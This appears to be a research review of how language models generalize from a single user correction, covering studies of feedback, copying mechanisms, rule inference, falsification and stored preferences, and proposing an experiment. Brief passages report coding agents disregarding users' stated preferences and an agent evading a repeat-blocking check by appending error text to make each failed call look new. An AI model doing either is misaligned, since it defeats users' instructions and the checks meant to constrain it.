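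In one example, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on side jobs and was instructed to decline unrelated questions. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and the model answered. The feedback pointed out that it should have declined. In each revision, the model kept its answer about painting and recommended a different side job, such as painting at live events or making pet portraits. It seems more likely that the model misunderstood the feedback than that it understood and failed to act, but nobody asked it what it thought the feedback meant. Calling such cases "understood but not acted on" assumes without evidence that the model understood the correction.

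The results also depended on the quality of the feedback. On a benchmark of specialist knowledge, models went on to meet 73.8% of the requirements they had first failed when the critic knew the grading criteria. When the critic didn't, they met 36.8%, about the same as when they made independent attempts without feedback. In many cases where models seem to ignore feedback, the feedback may not have been specific enough to act on.

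Capable models usually repair errors when the feedback is clear. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed this in tests with planted errors, and they also used 1,000 examples that were more natural. The larger model resolved the problem in 89% of these examples with feedback and 70% without it. The smaller model did so in 53% with feedback and 26% without it.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, tested a different way of giving models feedback. Normally, the user describes the mistake in a new message, and the model writes a new answer. With in-place feedback, the user edits the wrong passage in the model's answer and deletes the text that depended on it, and the model continues from there. GPT-5-mini made the edits in the experiments. Across three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in-place feedback led to higher accuracy on mathematics and science questions than the usual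 method and used 79.1% fewer tokens.

Choi and colleagues then used logic puzzles in which each cell of a grid has one correct value, such as who lives in which house. The feedback gave the correct values of two or four wrong cells. They measured separately how often a model fixed the named cells, fixed other wrong cells, and kept the correct ones. When the feedback came in ordinary messages, models became less likely to fix the named cells in later rounds, and after the first few rounds they seldom fixed any others. Editing the answer made both kinds of fix more common.

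The other wrong cells are the closest thing to siblings in any of these studies, but only in the sense that the feedback didn't mention them. If Eric lives in the second house, Alice must live somewhere else, so correcting one cell can logically determine another. Correcting "utilize" doesn't logically determine anything about "commence".

The other retry experiments don't test siblings at all, because a model could get full credit in them by changing only the corrected instance.

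### How a quoted mistake can lead to its own repetition

Editing the answer tells the model what was wrong and also removes the wrong text from the input. The removal may matter because language models can copy from their input. An ordinary correction leaves the mistake there and often repeats it by quoting it.

Part of how language models copy earlier text is well understood. A transformer contains many attention heads, small components that move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Some of these, called induction heads, continue repeated sequences. When a token (a word or part of a word) appears again, an induction head finds its earlier occurrence and makes the token that followed it more probable. If a draft contains "The team will utilize" and the model writes "The team will" again, an induction head can make "utilize" more probable, whatever the user has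 since said about that word.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, showed that models have concept heads, which copy meaning, as well as token heads, which copy individual tokens. They studied four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. To find out what each head did, they took its output from a text with a repeated sequence and inserted it into a run where the first copy had been scrambled. Output from token heads made the next token more probable, while output from concept heads made later tokens of a word more probable, which suggests that concept heads carried the whole word. The two groups hardly overlapped.

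The researchers then switched off one group at a time. Without the concept heads, models became worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy text exactly. Without the token heads, they could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. With 32 of its token heads switched off, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy. Llama-3-8B, in the same condition, rewrote a Python loop as shorter code with the same purpose. The separation was less clear in Pythia, the oldest of the four models.

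The token route could explain why a model repeats "utilize" after a correction. It can't easily explain why the model uses a similar word like "commence" unless that word is also in the conversation. The form of the correction may matter too, because "not 'utilize'" puts only the wrong word into the input, whereas "change 'utilize' to 'use'" also gives the model the right word to copy. Feucht and colleagues didn't test corrections, so all of this is an extrapolation from how the heads behave.

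### Separating the string from its meaning

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured the effect of a quoted mistake in small models used as agents. An agent writes tool calls, which are commands to other programs. If a call fails, most agent software adds the failed call and the error message to the input and lets the model try again. Gumaan tested whether the error message makes the model less likely to repeat the same call, as it should.

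Let a be the failed call, C the input before the attempt, and π(a | C) the probability that the model writes a after C. The corrective gain is

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C + a + error message)

A positive G means that the record of the failure made the call less likely, as intended. A negative G means that it made the call more likely. To find out why, Gumaan also measured the probability after a neutral message that acknowledged the call but didn't say whether it had worked. This separates two effects:

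- String effect = log π(a | C + a + neutral message) − log π(a | C)
- Meaning effect = log π(a | C + a + error message) − log π(a | C + a + neutral message)

The string effect is the effect of the call merely appearing in the input, and the meaning effect is the additional effect of reporting that it failed. The terms with the neutral message cancel, so the two effects sum to −G.

G was negative for all six models. The failed call's average probability among four candidate calls rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. Always choosing the most probable token would have reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases after the failure, compared with none before. The correct call also became more likely, because it shares most of its tokens with the failed one, but by much less.

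The string effect accounted for 83% of the total. In the largest model, for instance, the string effect was 11.67 and the meaning effect was 2.24. The meaning effect was positive, so the error message made a repeat slightly more likely, perhaps because it repeated the names of the tool and the faulty argument. When the models repaired short programs, the meaning effect was slightly negative in at least one model. That model evidently made some use of the error message, but its string effect was about a hundred times as large as its meaning effect.

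Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 tasks by itself with different records of its failures:

| What the agent's input contained after a failed call | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| The same, plus an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| A description of the error without the call | 16% | 33% |
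| Neither the call nor the error | 80% | 33% |
| The call and the error, with exact repeats blocked | 8% | 42% |

The instruction not to repeat calls had no clear effect on repetition, though the agent solved more tasks, for reasons Gumaan couldn't identify. Deleting the failed call from the context was the worst option, because the model always chose the most probable token and so made the same call when given the same input. A user who starts a new conversation without the correction puts the model in much the same position.

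Blocking repeats reduced repetition the most but didn't help the agent solve more tasks. In one task, the agent kept the faulty call and appended pieces of the error message, which made each attempt technically new. Such a block is also instance-level by design, so blocking "utilize" would not prevent "commence".

The largest model in these experiments had 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models people usually correct. Within each model family, the larger model had a weaker tendency to repeat, mainly because it copied less. A line through all the results would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out a single model moves that point to anywhere from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan therefore rejects this extrapolation as a prediction.

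### Forbidding a word by name

A correction like "don't write 'utilize'" may also work against itself because it has to name the word it forbids. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested how often this happens in Qwen2.5-7B. Rana used 2,500 prompts that each had one natural answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and instructed the model to reply with one word other than that answer.

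Failures depended on how probable the forbidden word had been to begin with. If P₀ is its probability without the instruction, the chance of a violation was roughly

σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀)

where σ again turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When P₀ was below 0.2, the model used the forbidden word in 5% of its answers. When P₀ was at least 0.8, it did so in 44%.

Naming the word sometimes backfired. In 27% of failures and 13% of successes, the instruction made the forbidden word more probable than it had been without any instruction. In another 40% of failures, the instruction lowered the word's probability noticeably but not enough, and in the rest it changed little, so most failures were cases of weak suppression. Rana also found that the model's attention went more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this pattern is not a good explanation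 for the failures.

These prompts are harder than a typical correction because they leave no good alternative. France has no other capital, whereas "use" can replace "utilize" almost anywhere. Even so, the results suggest that a correction will fail most often for the words a model is most likely to write. They also suggest a reason to name the category instead of the word. Rana proposes "Do not mention any cities" instead of forbidding "Paris", but hasn't tested it. A user could similarly object to inflated verbs without quoting one.

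### Larger models and longer tasks

The best evidence that past mistakes affect large models comes from tasks with many simple steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) planted different numbers of errors in the record of a model's earlier steps and measured its accuracy at step 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. Larger models were no less affected, including leading models that answered without reasoning first. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarizes these experiments, the effect disappeared when the models reasoned before they answered.

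Self-conditioning is broader than copying. The steps involved looking up values and keeping a running total, so the next wrong answer need not already appear in the input. A model seems to continue a record full of errors with more errors. This could affect siblings too, since a draft full of inflated verbs may make new ones more likely. But unlike a correction, these records did not mark the errors as errors.

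A record of failure may also make a model more likely to fail its next attempt at a whole task. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) describes this with a formula. If each of T steps fails with probability ε₀ on a clean attempt and ε₁ after a failed one, the chances of completing the task are (1 − ε₀)ᵀ and (1 − ε₁)ᵀ. Gumaan reports that fitting this formula to data on real software problems put ε₁ at 7.1 times ε₀. For a ten-step task with ε₀ at 2%, that would cut the chance of success from 82% to 22%. However, attempts after a failure are more often at hard tasks, so a formula that doesn't account for difficulty could overstate the effect of the record.

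Yen and colleagues provide some evidence against the copying explanation in newer models. They replaced the earlier attempts in the input with a summary, which should have helped if the exact wording of past mistakes were the main obstacle. The change made little difference on coding and instruction-following tasks, and it lowered success by 6 to 14 percentage points on three other benchmarks. A summary can leave out useful details, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of wording, but it gives no sign that these models would do better without their old mistakes in the input.

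Copying therefore explains repeated mistakes well in very small models, but it is a doubtful explanation for capable models that reason before they answer. It also doesn't fit the failures that Zhou and colleagues saw, because an agent that leaves debug files behind isn't repeating a string from the user's complaint. Their description, that agents lose track of a preference during a long task or put the task first, fits those failures better. The same could happen with "commence" if a model is writing a long technical report and the correction came many pages earlier.

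## Whether putting the rule into words helps

A model might do better if it first wrote down the rule it inferred from a correction. After a user changes "utilize" to "use", the model could write "the user prefers plain verbs to inflated ones" and continue the report with that sentence in its input. It could then check "commence" against that rule instead of working out the category again on every page.

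The four views differ on whether writing the rule down should help. If models infer the category but fail to use it, a written rule should help, much as a list of properties helped GPT-4o in the number game. If they match by similarity, the rule is a separate guess that may be worse than their unexplained behaviour, as it often was in *MIRAGE*, and following it could do harm. If the correction doesn't show how widely it applies, writing a rule adds no information about what the user meant and can make a guess look like a fact.

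In all these cases the model writes the rule, so the rule can be wrong in a way that a user's own instruction can't. The model can write it in its reasoning, where it usually affects one answer, or in a memory, where it can affect every later conversation.

### Reasoning before answering

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which usually helps with mathematics and logic. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether it also helps models find a pattern in examples. They gave 16 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, puzzles from nine datasets. Some puzzles required changing a grid of symbols or a list of numbers as the examples showed, and others required translating sentences into an artificial language. The models answered either directly or after writing out their reasoning.

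Direct answers were right more often than answers reached through ordinary reasoning, by 5.1 percentage points on average. Two more elaborate styles of reasoning trailed direct answers by 8.0 and 9.6 points. On the two datasets where the researchers could vary the number of examples, the gap between direct answers and ordinary reasoning grew as the examples increased from 3 to 15. The models evidently used the extra examples better when they didn't try to state a rule, even though more examples should make a rule easier to find.

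Part of the problem was that reasoning puts hundreds of words between the examples and the answer. To test the effect of this distance, the researchers had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a large number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this filler got longer. On two of the datasets, though, models did better after the filler than after reasoning, even when the filler was longer. The content of the reasoning must therefore have done some harm too.

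The harm seems to have come from wrong rules. In two datasets with known rules, models were worse at finding the rule than at applying a correct one that the researchers supplied. On one of these, a set of translation puzzles, models gave the right answer after reasoning in 16.7% of cases but both found the rule and applied it successfully in only 5.3%, so many right answers came with a wrong rule. Zheng and colleagues also found that, among the right answers that followed reasoning, cases with a wrong rule and a right direct answer outnumbered cases with a right rule and a wrong direct answer by 3.6 to 1 on these puzzles and by 7.5 to 1 on number lists. Whatever let the models answer directly seems to have also helped them reach the right answer after they had stated a wrong rule.

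Reasoning models didn't clearly do better than models that answered directly. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, about the same as DeepSeek-V3 answering directly (26.5%). Two other reasoning models, o1-mini and QwQ-32B, scored 18.7% and 13.5%, below all four models that answered directly.

### Ordinary and hidden rules in games

*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) required models to state the rule, whereas in *The Curse of CoT* a model could get the right answer without one. The researchers showed eight models short records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games and asked them to work out the rules. Each game combined ordinary rules with invented ones. For example, one chess piece moved any number of squares in a straight line and then one square diagonally, and in the dice game, a roll whose total was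 a prime number beat everything else. GPT-4o judged whether each stated rule matched the real one.

Most models found more than 90% of the ordinary rules. The four reasoning models did consistently worse on the special rules than the four non-reasoning models. For one chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while their reasoning counterparts were right less than 25% of the time.

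Some of the gap may reflect model size, however, because these counterparts were not closely matched. The version of DeepSeek-R1 in this study had 32 billion parameters, a small fraction of DeepSeek-V3's size, and two of the other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and Grok-3-Mini, were also small for their time. OpenAI's o3 was the only leading reasoning model in the comparison.

Depending on the game and model, 40% to 61% of the errors in three models' failed reasoning involved arithmetic where it didn't belong, such as treating card suits as numbers. In another 10% to 29%, the model drew a general rule from a few examples without checking it, and in 11% to 26% it invented a rule that nothing in the record supported. If a user corrected "utilize" to "use", a model making the first kind of error might count seven letters in one word and three in the other, and conclude that the user wants three-letter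 words.

Jin and colleagues use a simple model to describe how such mistakes spread. Let e be the difference between what the model currently believes and the right answer. Each reasoning step changes it to

new e = (1 − γα) × old e + γ × noise

where α, between −1 and 1, is how well the step addresses the real question, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how far the step changes the model's belief. A relevant step (positive α) shrinks the existing error, and a misleading one (negative α) enlarges it. An irrelevant step (α = 0) only adds noise.

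The researchers conclude that there is a best length of reasoning, after which the error grows again. This requires later steps to be worse than earlier ones, because the average squared error moves in only one direction if all steps are equally good.

The researchers then gave the reasoning models a template that required them to list the relevant objects, propose rules and check them against further cases. Worked examples showed how to do this without arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens kept the reasoning short. In chess and dice, guided reasoning raised accuracy on several special rules by 20% to 40%. With all three measures, the reasoning models outperformed the others in most games. Their earlier trouble therefore came more from badly directed reasoning than from reasoning itself.

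### Learning from unexplained mistakes

When a user corrects "utilize" without giving a reason, the model has to work out what was wrong with it. *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) compares mathematical mistakes shown with and without explanations. One problem is to find the number of calories in a box of four bags, each with 20 cookies of 20 calories. The wrong answer correctly gives 400 calories per bag but then divides by four instead of multiplying by four to get 1,600.

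The researchers gave seven models eight worked problems in one of three forms:

- the right answer alone
- a wrong answer, an explanation of the mistake and the right answer
- the wrong and right answers with no explanation

The models then solved new problems, repaired wrong answers, or judged whether an answer or a single step was correct.

Unexplained mistakes worked best, beating explained mistakes in 88% of the combinations of model, dataset and task, and right answers alone in 85%. On new school-level arithmetic problems, for example, Cohere's Command R+ model solved 69.7% with right answers alone, 76.0% with explained mistakes and 79.9% with unexplained ones. The average advantage on new problems was smaller, at a little under two percentage points over either alternative. Unexplained mistakes also usually beat a prompt of about the same length with 14 right answers, so prompt length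 doesn't fully explain the advantage.

The models could explain mistakes without having seen explanations. Four people rated 300 explanations that models wrote while judging answers, using a scale from 0 (poor) to 2 (good). The average was 0.98 when the models had seen mistakes without explanations, 1.01 when they had seen mistakes with explanations, and 0.68 when they had seen only right answers. This supports the idea that models can infer what was wrong from a wrong answer and its replacement.

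The result seems to conflict with two earlier ones, but those studies used different kinds of examples. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense showed models pairs of wrong and right labels, and the models' scores fell sharply. Unlike a wrong solution, a wrong label doesn't show the step where the mistake happened. Si and colleagues found that explanations helped GPT-3 a great deal, but their examples fitted two features equally well, and the explanation specified which one counted. In the cookie problem, the right answer already removes that ambiguity. "Change 'utilize' to 'use'" is more like the ambiguous examples, so a user's reason could still help there, but a reason that the model makes up adds no information.

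### Testing a guess on a case that should fail

A model that has written down a rule can look for cases that would prove it wrong. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule. They could propose other sets of three and learn whether each one fitted. Many people guessed a rule like "even numbers going up by two" and tried 8, 10, 12. Those numbers fitted both their guess and the real rule, which was any three increasing numbers, so the test couldn't tell the two apart. Trying 1, 2, 3 is more informative because those numbers don't fit the guess, so a yes shows that the guess is wrong.

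The best test depends on how the guess differs from the real rule. Suppose a user dislikes inflated verbs:

| The model's guess | What is wrong with it | A test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Only "utilize" | Too narrow | "Commence", which the guess allows but the user dislikes |
| All formal wording | Too broad | "In the event of", which the guess forbids but the user accepts |
| Verbs ending in "-ize" | Too narrow and too broad | "Commence", or "organize", which the guess forbids but the user accepts |

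A guess at the rule can be too narrow and still pass any number of tests on the cases it covers. This matters for corrections because a single corrected word easily suggests a narrow guess.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version of Wason's task. In each game, the first three numbers fitted at least four rules. For instance, −9, 55 and −71 are all odd, have the largest number in the middle, mix positive and negative, and include a multiple of three. For 45 rounds, the model alternated between guessing the rule and testing three new numbers. It succeeded if any of its guesses was right.

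Three of the study's models can run with or without reasoning, which allows the cleanest comparison of the two. Turning reasoning on raised the success rate from 6% to 21% for Qwen3-8B, from 23% to 34% for Qwen3-14B and from 33% to 41% for Qwen3-32B. Surprisingly, it also made the models less likely to test cases that their guess ruled out. They ran between 0.35 and 0.72 such tests for every test that fitted the guess without reasoning, and between 0.14 and 0.19 with it. Reasoning must have helped in some other way, perhaps by producing better guesses.

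Two prompts that called for more searching tests helped reasoning models further. One told the model to pick a property of its last three numbers and try the opposite. The other had it look for two rules at once, one for the numbers that fitted and one for those that didn't. Across these two prompts, the average success rate of the six reasoning models rose from 42% to 56%. Models answering without reasoning rose only from 19% to 25% with the first prompt and fell to 13% with the second.

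The first prompt also helped in a different game, in which the model works out which objects switch on a machine, raising the reasoning models' average from 52% to 62%. Jhaveri and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on tests it had proposed under this prompt in the number game. The trained model was better at retrying competition mathematics problems when told only that its answer was wrong. It eventually solved 60% of one set of problems, compared with 33% before training.

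### Rules about the meanings of words

Number rules differ quite a bit from a user's taste in verbs. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) used categories of words instead. A game with the hidden rule "animals" might start with a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsier. The first three items always came from a narrower category, here vertebrates, so that the natural first guess would be too narrow. The model could test further sets of three and had 20 turns to name the rule. A second copy of the same model judged the tests and guesses.

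Across 12 models that each played 100 games, reasoning models mostly did better than models that didn't reason first. GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule in 75% of games and GPT-OSS-120B in 68%, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model without reasoning. But the smallest reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano (12%) and Qwen3.5-9B (21%), did worse than every model without reasoning.

The better models also tested their guesses more rigorously. Only 27.3% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests used cases it expected to fit its guess, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without reasoning. Within individual games, relying heavily on cases the model expected to fit also strongly predicted failure, while mistakes by the judging copy made no clear difference.

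In failed games, models often turned to rules about surface properties of the words, such as "all items start with the letter a". At least one guess of this kind appeared in 92.0% of GPT-5.2-Chat's failed games and 97.6% of those played by GLM-5, another fairly successful model, significantly more than in the games they won. These guesses may not have caused the failures, because a game ended as soon as the model named the rule. Failed games therefore lasted longer, which gave the model more time to run out of plausible guesses.

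Still, the drift shows what a poor rule for a correction might look like. A model that finds no good explanation for the change to "utilize" may base its rule on the word's ending or length. Such a rule would apply to "organize" and miss "commence", much as the similarity view predicts, even though the model reached it by deliberate reasoning.

### Why reasoning helped in some studies and hurt in others

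The studies in which reasoning hurt used models from 2024 and early 2025, and the strongest models in *FALSIFYBENCH* are newer. But the task seems to matter at least as much as the model's age, because some models appear both in studies where reasoning hurt and in studies where it helped. QwQ-32B had the lowest score among the reasoning models compared in *The Curse of CoT*, and it did badly on Jin and colleagues' special rules, where GPT-4o did better. In the number game of *Failing to Falsify*, however, QwQ-32B found 50% of the rules and GPT-4o found 11%.

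The main difference is that the first two studies gave the models a fixed set of examples, while the discovery games let them request more. With fixed examples, a model that reasons its way to a wrong rule may just apply it. In a discovery game, further examples can show that the rule is wrong, and the model can use the remaining turns to replace it. Model quality also matters, since GPT-5-Nano had the same opportunity and mostly failed. Reasoning models may have become better at following fixed examples since early 2025, as Beger and colleagues' grid puzzles suggest, but none of these studies compares reasoning with direct answers on the strongest models of late 2026.

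An ordinary correction is more like the fixed examples, because users don't want to answer 20 questions about verbs. But the model can still test its guess by checking it against wording the user left unchanged or by asking one well-chosen question. For example, asking "Should I change 'commence' too?" can reveal that a guess limited to "utilize" is too narrow, which asking about another "utilize" would not.

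### Storing feedback for later cases

*Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) introduced FBNet, an early system that reused stored feedback and relied on people to write the rules. FBNet corrected another model's lists of steps for everyday goals. One list, for seeing an alligator, allowed driving to the zoo and getting into the car in either order. The user gave a general rule as feedback, "Get in a car before driving". A second model, trained on 843 examples, turned such feedback into a specific edit. The system stored the feedback with the faulty list and reused it when a sufficiently similar list came up.

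With the right feedback for each list, FBNet produced exactly the expected edit 38% of the time, compared with 3.5% for a model that received no feedback. With feedback on the wrong subject, the rate fell to 3%, so almost all of the benefit depended on the feedback being relevant. The researchers also tested whether feedback could be reused on 72 altered lists, in which a bus might become a train, or lifting the blinds might become opening an oven door. The exact-match rate was 6.9% without feedback, 16.7% with feedback recalled from earlier cases and 22.2% with the right feedback supplied directly. General rules carried over to new cases, but the researchers had built those cases to contain the same mistakes as the originals.

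Users seldom write general rules, so later systems had the model infer them. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, introduced a method called CIPHER for a writing assistant whose user edits its drafts. It works in four steps:

1. Infer. After a substantial edit, the model writes a short description of a preference that would explain it, such as "bullet points, brief".
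2. Store. The program saves this description with a numerical summary of the document that the draft was based on.
3. Retrieve. When a new document arrives, the program finds the stored preferences from the most similar documents, either one or five of them.
4. Combine. If there are several, the model merges them into one description, which goes into the prompt for the new draft.

If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER treats the preference it just used as correct and stores it without inferring a new one.

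Gao and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 as both the assistant and a simulated user, over 200 summaries and 200 emails. The user's preferences depended on the source of the document, which the assistant didn't know. The user wanted bullet points for Wikipedia pages, for example, and playful storytelling for news articles. The researchers measured how many tokens the user had to add, delete or replace in total, so lower numbers are better:

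| What the assistant used from earlier edits | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference, inferred from the first edits and applied to everything | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference, inferred afresh from all edits so far | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| The five edits from the most similar documents | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| The same five edits, with a preference inferred before writing | 40,747 | 24,292 |
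| CIPHER with five stored preferences | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

For summaries, applying a single rule to every document increased the user's work by 35% compared with learning nothing, an early example of a preference applied in the wrong context. Stating a preference just before writing reduced editing of the emails by a quarter compared with using the raw edits alone, but slightly increased editing of the summaries. CIPHER did better than both approaches on both tasks. It interpreted each edit separately and soon after the user made it, which may be easier than finding one preference behind five edits with different purposes.

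The last row shows that GPT-4 could follow a correct preference fairly well, so most of the remaining work came from wrong or incomplete rules rather than a failure to follow them. CIPHER's description was closer to the correct preference than to any other source's preference in only 48% of summaries and 47% of emails, compared with 20% and 25% for guessing.

### Separating lasting preferences from one-off requests

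CIPHER turned a whole edit into one description, but real feedback often mixes lasting preferences with one-time instructions. For example, a user who writes "Keep it short, and mention the Friday deadline" may want every email to be short but needs the deadline mentioned in only this one.

*Learning What to Keep* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SkillGrain, a method that trains models to separate reusable rules from temporary requirements. A model splits each piece of feedback into small rules and marks each one as reusable or not. The program adds only the reusable rules to a list that the model reads before later requests. TellOnce also filters out temporary requirements, but SkillGrain trains the model that makes the decision.

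The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For an updated list of rules, the score is

R = v × (number of preferences handled correctly + 2⁻ⁿ) ÷ (D + 1)

where D is the number of preferences that the researchers check and n is the number of one-off details that the model wrongly stored. The factor v is 1 if the model was right about whether the list needed updating at all, and 0 otherwise. If a model handles all of three preferences correctly but stores one detail that it shouldn't, it scores (3 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.875.

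Training also scores the wording of each rule separately from the decision to keep it. It can therefore reward a model for interpreting a request correctly while penalizing it for storing the rule. The same model then writes using the best list it produced, and training scores that writing separately.

The researchers used five kinds of writing task. They trained on topic posts, emails and business reviews, and tested on these and on two new kinds, product reviews and research abstracts. A program and a language model produced the feedback, so the researchers knew which parts were meant to last. The writing score averages four measures: length, use of the first person, one stylistic habit such as exclamation marks, and whether details from earlier requests leaked in. These are the average scores out of 100 for three small models:

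| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 70.4 | 73.1 | 77.0 |
| Earlier feedback placed in the prompt | 70.3 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| Rules updated from feedback, no training | 71.3 | 72.5 | 76.7 |
| SkillGrain's splitting and sorting, no training | 69.4 | 70.9 | 77.2 |
| Training on the writing only | 80.0 | 82.2 | 85.5 |
| Training on the writing and the list of rules, without separate scores for each rule | 80.4 | 82.2 | 86.0 |
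| SkillGrain | 82.0 | 84.0 | 87.3 |

Without training, writing rules down barely helped these models, even when the feedback was split into smaller rules. Most of the later improvement came from training the model to write rules. SkillGrain scored about two points higher than training on the writing alone, and that difference is a rough measure of the gain from learning to keep the right rules. In a separate test, SkillGrain's average fell by 1.8 to 3.0 points when the model revised the whole list at once instead of splitting the feedback.

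The researchers also tried four preferences that the training hadn't covered, such as avoiding hedging words and writing without lists. On 40 pairs of requests, SkillGrain's models followed them 82.5%, 72.5% and 82.5% of the time. The method in the next-to-last row of the table reached 80.0%, 72.5% and 77.5%, a difference of at most two pairs. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may need less help deciding what to keep.

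Wang and colleagues tested whether a preference lasts from one request to the next, which is different from whether a correction extends to other members of the same category. A model could learn to keep replacing "utilize" with "use" in later requests, but store this as a rule about that one word and still write "commence".

### When a written rule carries a correction further

A written rule extends a correction to other cases when it names what they have in common with the corrected one. If a user corrects "utilize" and the model's input includes "prefer plain verbs", the model has a reason to avoid "endeavour" too, even though the two words look nothing alike. This works best when the evidence already shows which category the user meant or the model can test its guess, and when the memory also records where the preference applies.

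If the model guesses the wrong rule, storing that rule can make the mistake harder to undo. Suppose the user changed "utilize" to "use" because they prefer plainer words, but the model stores only "the user dislikes verbs ending in '-ize'". In later conversations it will rewrite "organize" and keep "commence", and nothing in its input will show that the rule was a guess. If it had also stored the original correction, it could reconsider the rule when the user restored "organize". Gao and colleagues compared stored preferences with stored edits, but they didn't test a memory that kept both, so their study doesn't show whether keeping the correction alongside the rule helps.

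Users can also confirm a wrong rule by saying nothing. The simulated user in CIPHER's test wanted summaries of research papers in the style of a tweet with emojis. By the 20th document, the assistant's description of this preference included bullet points, which the user had asked for only in summaries of Wikipedia pages, and it still included them at document 193. CIPHER treats a lightly edited draft as evidence that the preference it inferred was right, so a mistake that the user tolerates can go back into memory as if the user had approved it. The assistant could have tested the rule by leaving out the bullet points once and seeing whether the user put them back.

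## How to measure generalization from a correction

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have corrected a current model once in a conversation and then measured how the effect changes from close siblings to distant ones. Some similar studies give the model worked examples instead of a correction. Others correct the model but then test only rewordings of the same question, or only cases outside the correction's scope. An experiment that made one correction and then tested both close and distant siblings could distinguish between the four views, and researchers already use each part of this design in existing studies.

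### Six kinds of test case

Take the correction of "utilize" to "use" again, and suppose the experimenter has decided in advance that this user objects to inflated verbs. The model then gets further writing tasks, each of which calls for one kind of wording:

| Kind of case | Example | What the user wants |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected instance | The sentence the user objected to | "Use" |
| Paraphrase | "Staff are utilizing the new software" | "Using" |
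| Close sibling | "Employ", in "employ the new method" | "Use" |
| Distant sibling | "Commence", in "work commences in May" | "Begins" |
| Near-scope case | A supplier's quoted words, which include "utilize" | No change |
| Unrelated case | The date of a meeting | No change |

Researchers have to decide what "close" means before they run the test. "Employ" is close to "utilize" in meaning, and "finalize" is close to it in spelling. A model that replaced "finalize" with "finish" but kept "employ" would be generalizing by spelling, and researchers could detect this only by testing both kinds of close sibling.

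Near-scope cases are most informative when they differ from an in-scope case in only one respect. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of remembered preferences, keeps the preference and the request the same and changes only the situation, so that the preference should guide the answer in one version but not in the other. For "utilize", one version could have the model describe the software in its own words, and the other could have it quote the supplier's description.

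Each test should run on its own copy of the conversation. Otherwise, if a model writes "begin" in one test, that word is in its input for the next, and the later results partly reflect the model's own writing. In MemPABench, Li and colleagues ran every test on a separate branch and then discarded any change to the assistant's memory.

### Four conditions to compare

A model that writes "begin" after the correction might have written it anyway. The same tests therefore have to run in four conditions:

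- no correction, where the user just asks for the next page
- an irrelevant correction, such as a change to the date of a meeting
- the correction of "utilize"
- the stated-rule condition, where the user writes "Prefer plain verbs to inflated ones"

The irrelevant correction matters because any complaint might make a model more careful with its wording, and extra text in the prompt can also do harm. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, gave a small reasoning model programming problems along with a solved example. The model's success rate rose from 26% to 65% when the example was the solution to the same problem, and fell to 21% when it was the solution to a randomly chosen problem. The success rate with the matching solution was therefore 44 percentage points higher than with a random one, but only 39 points higher than with no example.

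The stated-rule condition is needed because models also break rules that users state, as the coding agents that Zhou and colleagues tested often did.

### What each view predicts

| View | Siblings after one correction | Near-scope cases | The most telling comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models match by similarity | Close ones change much more than distant ones | Those containing "utilize" change more than distant siblings do | Nothing changes when the evidence about the category changes but the wording doesn't |
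| Models infer the category | Close and distant ones change about equally if the category is clear | Little change | Siblings change less if the user left "commence" alone in the same draft |
| The scope is open | Results depend on the model's guess, and people disagree too | Results depend on the guess | A few words about the scope remove most mistakes |
| Models understand but fail to act | Siblings stay wrong, though the model can describe the category | Little change | Siblings often stay wrong with the rule stated |

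A model could generalize less to distant siblings than to close ones either because it relies on similarity or because it infers a category but is unsure how broad it is. The comparisons in the last column distinguish between the views better, because each changes something that matters on one view but not on another.

A model can also fit more than one row. For example, it might infer the category from the correction but stop applying it partway through the text, leaving some siblings wrong in both the correction and stated-rule conditions.

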